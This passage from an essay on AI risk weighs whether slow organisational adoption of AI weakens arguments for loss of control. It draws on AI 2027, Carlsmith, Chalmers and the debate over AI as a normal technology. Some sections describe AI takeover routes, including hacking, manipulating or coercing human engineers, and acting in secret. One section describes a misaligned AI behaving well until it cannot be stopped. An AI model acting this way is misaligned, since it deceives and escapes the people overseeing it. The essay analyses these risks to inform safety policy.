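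Governments that live on oil revenue are the closest existing case, since they need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, shows that this doesn't always happen. But even an autocrat with plenty of oil needs human soldiers, so the comparison may understate how much AI could reduce a government's need for its citizens.

The objection applies fully here because nearly every step depends on organisations having handed over the work to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of this route in which AI's abilities lead to widespread use, which pushes people out of paid jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to live.

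Suppose that labour's share of income falls in proportion to the work that AI takes over, so that it drops from 60% to 20% when AI does two thirds of the work. If AI's share of the work follows a logistic curve with speed b, it takes 5.3/b years to rise from 1% to two thirds. At a speed of 0.46, which is fast enough for AI to reach half of the work in ten years, this takes between 11 and 12 years. At 0.12, the speed at which electric motors spread in factories, it takes 44 years. An objector who could establish the lower speed would therefore show that labour's share takes over thirty years longer to fall to 20%.

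Wages might not give much warning, though. In a simplified projection, Kulveit and colleagues show wages rising while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapsing before automation is complete. Slow adoption could therefore look good for workers until near the end.

Parts of the process could also happen before AI has replaced many workers. People can turn to AI for news or companionship without their employer's permission. Students may stop training for work they expect AI to take, and firms may stop paying for the training, which would make handing that work to AI harder to refuse later. Soldiers and police are a small share of the workforce, so a government could stop depending on their consent while most people still had jobs.

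### Takeover through a few adopters

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI company uses its own systems to do AI research, so each generation helps to build a more capable one. Politicians and military leaders come to rely on systems that are far more capable than they are and have different aims. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project writes that most of its case for AI's importance depends on adoption by the AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military.

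Very few people have to change how they work for this to begin. If the leading AI companies employed 10,000 researchers in total, that would be equal to less than 0.01% of the US workforce. AI could take over all of their work without noticeably changing the results of any national adoption survey.

These companies also adopt AI quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on a broad index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The models responsible had finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic hadn't released any of them. So its researchers were relying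 on new models within months of the end of training, and perhaps within weeks.

Fast adoption did not speed up the whole project in proportion. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the project's overall speedup of 1.9 times. They may have overestimated the gain, and even a much faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to run.

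In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports no sign of a bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, places the result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027* and says a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without people less than a year away. One company's figures over one year are weak evidence for that date, but they are good evidence that the adoption lag inside such a company is short.

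### What a two-week wait reveals

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposes rules for AI companies and lists steps Anthropic would take on its own. One of these steps is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable.

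Anthropic's promise to wait two weeks before using a new model in its research restricts it only if its researchers would otherwise start sooner. A company that normally took six months could make the same promise without changing anything. So the lag between a model existing and Anthropic's researchers using it is normally under 14 days, whereas the firms in Mansfield's study took years.

Amodei also recommended that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what each wait would achieve if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid improvement.

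| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to AI that can do all AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They also concern what AI can do, not how many offices use it, but on this route AI's ability inside the company matters first.

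The total delay can be longer than a single wait because each new model starts late. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations separate the start of self-improvement from the point of no return. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. His calculation assumes that research stops during each wait. If the previous model continues the research at half the new model's speed, each wait delays progress by only seven days, and all six delay it by 42.

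### From the laboratory to the government

The evidence for rapid adoption is weaker outside the companies. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies, but admits that it doesn't know in detail what the military uses AI for. A ministry where half the staff consult a chatbot hasn't given AI any authority. Similarly, British banks use many AI agents but mostly haven't let them make payments.

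Hours of use may be the wrong measure of AI's influence on a government, however. When the Trump administration announced new tariffs in 2025, several news outlets reported that staff might have got the formula from a chatbot, because four popular models suggested a similar one. The administration denied it. If the reports were right, a single conversation helped set American tariffs on many countries, and a survey of working hours would have missed it. The AI Futures Project uses the case to argue that AI's influence doesn't depend on how long people use it. That seems correct, but officials can stop taking bad advice from AI, and a takeover would require them to depend on it in a way they couldn't end.

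Slow adoption elsewhere could still affect this route, because training new models is expensive and firms that don't buy AI don't help pay for it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption those scenarios share. *AI 2027* also depends on uninterrupted progress, at least for a few years. Investors who expect future sales can fund that progress for a while, but probably not for the decades that the objection predicts adoption will take.

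Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improving AI could upset their thesis. *AGI is not a milestone* adds that it might bring some sudden changes even if AI spread slowly through the economy. They doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen, because AI research also depends on computing power, costs and real-world data. But they still want early-warning systems for it. So even the best-known defenders of slow diffusion don't rely on it alone to rule out this route to loss of control.

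### Whether automated research would be enough

The route to loss of control in *AI 2027* depends on AI that is good at AI research soon becoming good at politics, strategy and engineering too. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it wouldn't. If Reed is right, slow adoption becomes relevant again.

Reed begins by observing that AI gets good at what it can practise. It could practise coding because programmers had left an enormous stock of real code online. Most work has no such stock, because the internet is full of advice about how to negotiate or run a company but has few records of each step people took and how things turned out. Reed compares learning from such advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

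Reed argues that the ability to learn more from each example wouldn't help future AI when there are no examples. Simulations wouldn't be enough either, because AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated success at an unfamiliar task would be a success in reality. Some of the necessary facts don't exist yet, since nobody knows what customers will choose until someone offers them the choice. AI would therefore have to acquire most skills by working in the real economy, and progress would depend on how quickly firms adopted it.

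The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. AI that improved itself in isolation would get better at tests without improving as much at the work. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. If grading is that unreliable in software, where it is easy to check whether a program runs, it is likely to be worse in diplomacy.

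Reed calls the claim about missing data partly a guess, and it is open to two objections. One is that AI might get enough practice with much less adoption than step 1 requires. Suppose AI must settle 50,000 real insurance claims to become as good as an experienced claims handler. An insurer with 50 handlers, each settling 1,000 claims a year, could supply them in a year, while every other insurer carried on as before. Reed's argument requires only a little adoption, though in many fields. Reed acknowledges that AI companies could even set up their own businesses in those fields to get the experience.

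The other objection is that a takeover might not need most skills. Breaking into computer systems mostly involves code, so AI can practise it in a data centre on copies of real software. Designing weapons that work on a battlefield, or running a country afterwards, would take experience that a data centre can't provide. Reed's bottleneck could therefore delay a takeover by years if AI needs to be good at war and government, but it protects people very little if hacking and a few well-placed human allies are enough.

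### AI that could do without people

An AI system that killed everyone would soon stop running if people had been maintaining its power supply. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, used this fact to define a milestone, "a completely self-sufficient AI population". Such a population includes the AI systems and their chips, power stations, factories and robots, and it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

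An AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient if people still repaired the power stations, even if AI could do the repairs by operating robots. This definition of self-sufficiency therefore requires adoption, but only along one supply chain, not in unrelated industries such as insurance. AI systems would have to keep the electricity on and replace worn-out equipment. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings to house the chips, and find more power to run them.

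The post's author thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The author also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. The industry sells little that regulators control closely, its staff like new technology, and AI companies could buy or build any part of the chain that moved too slowly.

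That reasoning is convincing for chip design but less so for mines and power grids, which have local regulators, long-lived equipment and few software engineers. A self-sufficient AI population also needs every stage of its supply chain to be automated. Suppose there are 20 stages, and 19 take two years each to automate while the last takes ten. The population becomes self-sufficient only after ten years, although the average stage takes 2.4. The "most jobs" condition can hold while people still do a tenth of the work, but a few hundred irreplaceable technicians at one kind of factory would be enough to keep AI dependent on people.

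The limits on producing robots and chips apply here too. A chip factory needs chemicals, spare parts and lorries, and the firms that make those have suppliers of their own, so much of heavy industry might have to automate before human workers were no longer needed.

Such a delay would postpone extinction more than loss of control. An occupying army doesn't have to run the power stations itself if it can make the local engineers do it. The post's author similarly thinks that AI could take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks, and that it could manipulate or coerce them into building what it lacked. In *AI 2027*, the AI does some of this in secret. If AI could get people's cooperation that easily, the engineers might never go on the strike that is supposed to protect everyone.

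### Who decides how much power AI gets

Narayanan and Kapoor have a reply that applies to all of these routes. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they distinguish an AI system's capability to solve specified tasks correctly from its power to change its surroundings. Capability is a property of the system itself, but power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do.

They illustrate this with Amodei's earlier definition of "powerful AI". The definition begins with capabilities, such as proving theorems and writing excellent novels. It then lists ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people, which a system can do only if someone has given it a budget, a laboratory or authority over staff. They argue that people can choose to keep AI as a tool under human oversight, however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to want that oversight for commercial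 reasons, as the makers of self-driving cars have, and want regulation to add pressure where those reasons are too weak.

An economy could use AI for everything while people kept the power to stop it. This is a better objection than slow adoption, because it would still hold after adoption was complete. Anyone who argues directly from "AI is very capable" to "AI is in charge" would also have to justify that step.

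Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition limits the choice to keep people in charge. A company that has people check every decision is slower and has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, so it loses customers and investors to that rival. Countries that keep people in command of their defence and economy may fall behind countries that give AI more authority. Under this pressure, companies and countries can give up oversight even if they would prefer to keep it. The work may also become too fast and complicated for people to check, even if a company is willing to pay them to try.

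Whether a business has a reason to keep overseeing its AI depends on who would pay for a failure. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million a year on people who check its AI. Without them, there is a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost the insurer $100 million and everyone else $900 million.

- The insurer's own expected loss is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million a year, so it saves money by dismissing the checkers.
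- The expected loss to everyone is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, so the checkers are well worth having.

If a court made the insurer pay for all the damage, the insurer would have a reason to keep them. Liability works this way for cars, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's example. Liability works less well as the possible damage grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and it fails completely if a loss of control leaves no court to sue in.

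Anthropic's wait is a small test of both views. The company chose to restrict its own use of its best models, contrary to a strict version of the argument from competition. Amodei, its chief executive, explains such choices by a "race to the top", in which responsible practices help a company attract staff and rivals then copy those practices. But Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days when Amodei was recommending 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with other laboratories. Häggström complains that the company won't accept the longer wait without a guarantee that its competitors will too. Competition seems to have reduced the restraint by three quarters or more without eliminating it.

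AI could also gain power that nobody granted it, for example by breaking into computers or deceiving the people in charge. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restrictions are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would work against much more capable AI. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has good computer security but also tries hard to make sure its own officers aren't working for the enemy.

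Slow committees can't be relied on to block routes to loss of control that need only a few adopters, but a government would have only a few companies to regulate. A law requiring a waiting period would apply to perhaps half a dozen companies, whereas preventing gradual disempowerment might mean influencing decisions at millions of firms. Under such a law, American companies would not fall behind each other by waiting, but they could still lose ground to Chinese companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2025 to be at most six to twelve months behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than that lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

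## Deciding whether timing can be left out

People who make the sample argument can answer every point about speed by pointing out that they gave no date. AI would still end up doing most jobs even if organisations took forty years to hand them over. This answer is logically correct, but people who give it concede more than they seem to, because anyone who asks how likely the outcome is or what to do about it has to consider timing.

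### What an undated conditional claims

On the loose reading, in which "once" means only "sooner or later", step 1 fails only if the handover never happens. Slow adoption can lead to that indirectly, by giving governments time to stop the handover. Suppose AI becomes able to do most jobs in 2035, and in 2050, with a third of the jobs handed over, governments permanently reserve half of all jobs for people. AI then never takes over most jobs, even though it can do them, so step 1 is false.

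The wait also affects step 3, which applies if AI's aims "then" differ from people's. "Then" refers to the end of the handover, so the aims that matter are those of the systems doing the jobs at that point. After a forty-year lag, those systems might have little in common with the ones that could first do the work. Anyone who supports step 3 by pointing to the misbehaviour of present-day AI is therefore assuming a fairly short wait.

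Most readers will take "once" to mean "soon after", so an author who means only "sooner or later" should say so. Otherwise it's easy to answer an objection about slow adoption, such as how long factories took to switch to electric motors, by saying that the effects will come eventually, and then to recommend emergency laws that make sense only if they will come soon.

### Chalmers's time limits and exceptions

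Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows how to put time into such an argument without pretending to know a date. The philosopher David Chalmers was examining an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Chalmers breaks this into three premises:

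1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", and he defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He deliberately chose generous limits. Good had expected his machine by 2000, and later writers had named 2021 and 2030. Good's date passed without the machine, but that doesn't affect his 1965 reasoning about what such a machine could do.

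An exchange with the economist Robin Hanson shows why Chalmers kept the time limits in his argument. Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so people would eventually reach the same level. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that Hanson had ignored "the crucial temporal element". Three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. This reply works only because the original argument had a time limit. Step 1 is open to Hanson's objection if it has no time limit. The division of work could change in almost any way over unlimited time, and "AI will have most jobs sooner or later" becomes hard to distinguish from the remark that economies change.

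The exceptions need to be defined as carefully as the limits. Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and he defines a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. If progress stalled because each improvement in AI was much harder than the last, that would refute a premise rather than count as a defeater. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, read the phrase more broadly. He complained in an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that it meant absent anything that might get in the way, which would make Chalmers's claim trivially true.

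The definition does not settle how likely the outcome is, because that depends on how likely the defeaters are, as Prinz (2013) points out. A reader who wants a probability has to estimate the chances of war, prohibition and loss of interest, and those chances grow the more time there is for such things to happen.

The definition rests on a principle that Chalmers gives in a footnote: someone who has the capacity to do a thing, wants to enough, and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Step 1 makes a similar move from what AI can do to what organisations do with it, so its defenders could borrow the phrase "absent defeaters". They would then have to decide what counts as a defeater. A world war or a global ban could reasonably count. If they also include slow regulators, resentful staff and unwritten rules, the objection no longer applies, but step 1 then means only that firms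 will adopt AI unless something stops them. If they exclude those things, their time limit has to be long enough to allow for the delays those things cause.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) accounts for timing by setting a date, 2070. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that by then AI would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant it to have. He split the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the result of multiplying these probabilities.

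| By 2070 | Chance, given the rows above | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build, at an affordable price, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
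| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith stressed that the numbers were unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 his own estimate had risen to more than 10%.

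The table separates three questions that the phrase "once AI can do most jobs" combines: whether people can build the systems, whether they have reason to, and whether they deploy them with bad results. An objector who expects slow adoption can therefore identify exactly which estimate to change. If slow adoption halves the chance in the fourth row, from 65% to 32.5%, the total falls to 2.6%, without any claim about how fast AI improves. The objector would still have to argue for that change, because Carlsmith's systems need to be good at things like science, hacking and military strategy, not at most jobs. An insurer's reluctance to replace its claims handlers has little bearing on whether an army deploys such a system.

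Carlsmith chose 2070 to remind readers that they or their children should live to see whether the claims come true. He says that his main arguments don't need a particular date, although the date can affect how much today's systems reveal about future ones. He also says that his numbers would be higher with a later date, or if he assumed that the systems get built. Assuming that they become feasible by 2070 raises his total from 5.1% to about 8% (5.1% divided by the 65% probability he gives to that assumption). That figure still requires everything else in the table to happen by 2070, which would leave only five years if the systems became feasible in 2065. Carlsmith doesn't estimate the probability that the undated argument is right, so his 5% can't be quoted as that probability.

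*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises more loosely, replacing "by 2070" with "in the not-too-distant future". More people can accept that wording, but nobody could say in 2071 whether it had been right.

### What can happen during a lag

A simple formula shows how much a long lag could matter to an undated argument. Suppose that changes which would permanently prevent the outcome, such as an enforceable treaty or a reliable way to give AI the right aims, arrive at random at a rate of r a year. The chance that none arrives during a lag of L years is

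e^(−rL)

The rates in this table are invented, so the results are only an illustration.

| Lag | Outcome survives if r is 2% a year | Outcome survives if r is 5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 94% | 86% |
| 10 years | 82% | 61% |
| 40 years | 45% | 14% |

If r is 5% a year, showing that the lag is 40 years rather than three cuts the chance of the outcome from 86% to 14%, even if no obstacle is permanent. This is the best way to use slow adoption as an objection to the loose reading. At 2% a year, the chance is still almost half after a 40-year lag. If r is zero, a longer lag delays the outcome without making it less likely. Two people who agree about how slowly organisations adopt AI can therefore still disagree about the danger, because they expect people to use the time differently.

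Carlsmith gives reasons to think that r is well above zero. He expects people to see failures of growing severity and to respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and people avoid human cloning largely for ethical reasons. But he also describes how correction could fail. A safer system may cost more or do less, so cautious firms lose business to reckless ones. And an AI system with long-term aims may behave well for years after deployment because misbehaving isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught, in which case people learn nothing from the lag.

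The formula treats r as constant, although it could rise after a frightening accident or fall as firms and voters come to depend on AI. The lag also has to suit the scenario. If a takeover begins inside an AI company, the time insurers take is mostly irrelevant. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates a more relevant gap, between AGI and what he calls the "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years, 50% that it is under ten, and 75% that it is under fifty. At an r of 5%, the outcome has a 61% chance of surviving a ten-year gap but only an 8% chance of surviving a fifty-year one. Alexander's estimates are therefore compatible with almost any answer from "probably too late" to "probably fine".

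AI will keep improving during the lag. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that AI will take less than four years to go from doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs to outclassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, but he allows ten years for AI to take over half of knowledge work. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading. A safety method that worked on the AI of 2034 might then be useless by the time most firms had adopted AI at all, so the preventive change would have to keep working as AI improved.

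### Warning, or change stored up

A lag between when AI can do a job and when firms use it may give people less time to prepare than its length suggests. If AI can do the claims handler's job in 2033 and insurers don't use it until 2043, everyone seems to have ten years to prepare. But in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects chatbots to develop into drop-in remote workers. Firms have to do a lot of tedious integration work to get much out of the weaker systems that come first, while a drop-in worker needs far less. He thinks it plausible that this work will take longer than the improvement in AI, so that firms would still be connecting the weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrived, and much of the economic effect would come at once.

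In a hypothetical example, AI becomes able to do 20% of an insurer's claims work in 2028, 40% in 2030 and 60% in 2032, and the insurer needs three years to integrate each new system. In 2033, a system appears that can do all of the work and takes only a year to install.

| Year | Share of claims work AI could do | Share the insurer has handed over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 20% | 0% |
| 2030 | 40% | 0% |
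| 2031 | 40% | 20% |
| 2032 | 60% | 20% |
| 2033 | 100% | 40% |
| 2034 | 100% | 100% |

Someone who had only the right-hand column in 2033 would see a rise of 20 percentage points in two years and predict a full handover in 2039, but it happens the next year.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the last system being as easy to install as he expects. If a regulator took eight years to approve it, the jump would come in 2041 at the earliest. Those eight years would serve as a warning, because everyone could see that a machine could already do the whole job. People tend to miss what is coming during a lag before AI can do a job, but they can see it during a lag afterwards if they look at the trials and not just at the adoption figures.

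Even then, people might not react without a disaster. Alexander puts the chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return at 50%. He means an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks scared them about terrorism. One of his reasons for doubt is slow adoption, since people will probably wait until AI's errors are ironed out before letting it run anything dangerous. By the time an AI system with bad aims controls a power grid, it may be intelligent enough to wait until nobody can stop it. A clumsier system in the same position ten years earlier might have struck too soon and given itself away. This is speculative, but it means that an objector can't simply count both slow adoption and plenty of early warnings as grounds for optimism, because slower adoption may lead to fewer warnings.

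### Why advice needs dates

A government deciding what to do about AI can't leave timing out, because its measures take time and cost money. It can derive the kind of dates it needs from Alexander's forecasts. If we assume, for illustration, that the date of AGI and the length of the diffusion gap are independent, we can multiply their probabilities.

| AI does half of knowledge work by | How it could happen | Chance is at least |
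| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | AGI by 2027, then a gap under 3 years | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 (6%) |
| 2037 | AGI by 2027, then a gap under 10 years; or AGI from 2028 to 2034, then a gap under 3 years | 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16 (19%) |
| 2044 | AGI by 2034, then a gap under 10 years | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 (25%) |
| 2055 | AGI by 2045, then a gap under 10 years | 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 (38%) |

The true chances would be higher because the table leaves out other combinations, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a one-year gap.

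A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also calculated 1/16, and another who got about 6% was reasonably unsure whether the odds multiply. If AGI came early because AI had begun to improve itself, the same AI might speed up its own adoption, and the chance for 2030 would be higher than 6%. The chance would be lower if AGI came before there were enough chips to run it widely. Without the assumption of independence, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a gap under three years could be anything from zero to 25%.

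Suppose a treaty on AI takes ten years to negotiate and put into force. If a government starts in 2027, it has its treaty in 2037, and on these odds there is at least a 19% chance that AI is already doing half of knowledge work by then. If it starts in 2034, that chance is at least 25% by the time the treaty is in force. But suppose the government knew that AGI would arrive in 2034 and take forty years to spread, so that gradual loss of control was the only danger. It could then start as late as the 2050s with time to spare, and it would know far more about the systems it was regulating. The sensible time to start therefore differs by decades between the two cases, even though the undated argument is the same.

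Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think people have to act without knowing when it will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it is easier to predict that a technology is possible than to predict when it will be developed. The physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions, wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he couldn't have predicted that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

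Yudkowsky and Soares say that they can't predict the timing of AI advances, and they doubt that others can. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they moved the date to 2033. Superforecasters, people with a record of winning forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won one in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who wait for a reliable date may get one only when it's too late to act.

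Szilard's letter shows that people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing when it will happen, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky and Soares can do so for superhuman AI. Szilard had a physical mechanism that other physicists could test in a laboratory, and nobody can yet test superhuman AI that way.

"Nobody knows when" is also a claim about dates, because it means that near dates aren't ruled out. The case for acting now depends on that. If everyone were sure that dangerous AI was 200 years away, Yudkowsky and Soares's advice would make little sense, even if their prediction was correct. Not knowing the date is enough to justify precautions that require small sacrifices. Precautions that require large ones, such as a long halt to AI development, need at least a rough probability that the danger is close, because the losses in medical research or economic growth start straight away.

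### Whether looking further ahead is futile

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but decline to guess what comes after it. They write that at the start of the first Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They think people will see what comes next more clearly once the world they describe arrives. Until then, they want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand many kinds of shocks. In their view, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

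The forecasting record gives some support for leaving timing out. I. J. Good's forecast was too early, and the Metaculus forecasters moved their date by 16 years in two years. A plan tied to any of those dates would have needed rewriting almost at once.

Still, a forecaster needs to know less to make a conditional claim than to make a prediction. Nobody in 1790 could have described a computer, but someone could have worked out that if machines took over heavy labour, people who did it for a living would need other work. The sample argument is also conditional. It can be wrong, but an inability to describe the AI of 2060 isn't enough to make it so.

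Narayanan and Kapoor also make long-range forecasts. They expect AI to take decades to spread, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They could fairly say that the pace of change is easier to predict than its content. Defenders of the sample argument can make the same defense of their prediction that AI will end up with most jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to look further ahead because they reject the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If change is slow, people can safely wait for the next stage and then look ahead again, but they wouldn't have time to do that if AI went from one stage to the next in a couple of years. Their advice to postpone the question therefore depends on slow change and can't also serve as evidence for it. The AI Futures Project, which expects a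 fast takeoff, rejects the view that people shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate.

### What the two camps agree on

Some members of the two camps have worked out how much of their dispute affects the next few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in Asterisk magazine that November, lists eleven points on which they agree. It grew out of a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

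Both camps define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks gradually, as they build the necessary systems and come to trust the results. Workers whose tasks disappear will probably be able to move to new ones. Both also expect that if strong AGI is "developed and deployed" within the next decade, things won't be normal at all, because it would learn the new tasks better than the displaced workers could.

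The word "deployed" limits that second agreement to what follows once AI is both capable and deployed, so it doesn't support step 1 of the sample argument, which claims that ability leads to deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would have to develop through long use in the real world, which would limit its pace. So they haven't accepted that organisations would quickly adopt a finished system, because they think no such system will arrive before it is adopted.

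*AI 2027* predicts the opposite order, with AI companies automating their own research and AI's abilities advancing rapidly. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, a few years later than their estimates when they published the scenario. Both camps thought strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* camp thought this only slightly more likely than not. Both also expected people to still be doing most jobs early in 2029. They therefore disagree mostly about how and when the antecedent of step 1 could come true, and an undated argument specifies neither.

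Their shared advice is meant to hold whichever side is right about dates:

- Nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right aims, so people should treat every AI system as possibly having the wrong ones and should have other ways to control it.
- People shouldn't let current AI run critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
- AI companies should disclose their safety measures, accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers.
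- Governments need experts of their own who can track what AI can do and how far it has spread.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

These measures would be worth having whether AI takes three years to spread or forty, so people can adopt them without first agreeing on the date. The list doesn't include a pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence. Measures like those could be essential if strong AGI were five years away and very wasteful if it were fifty, and the two camps still disagree as much as ever about how far away it is.

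Both camps also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because people learn its strengths and weaknesses by using it. That fits Aschenbrenner's argument, since firms that adopt weaker systems promptly have fewer changes left to make later. The two camps said they were working together on ways to tell in advance which of their two futures is coming.
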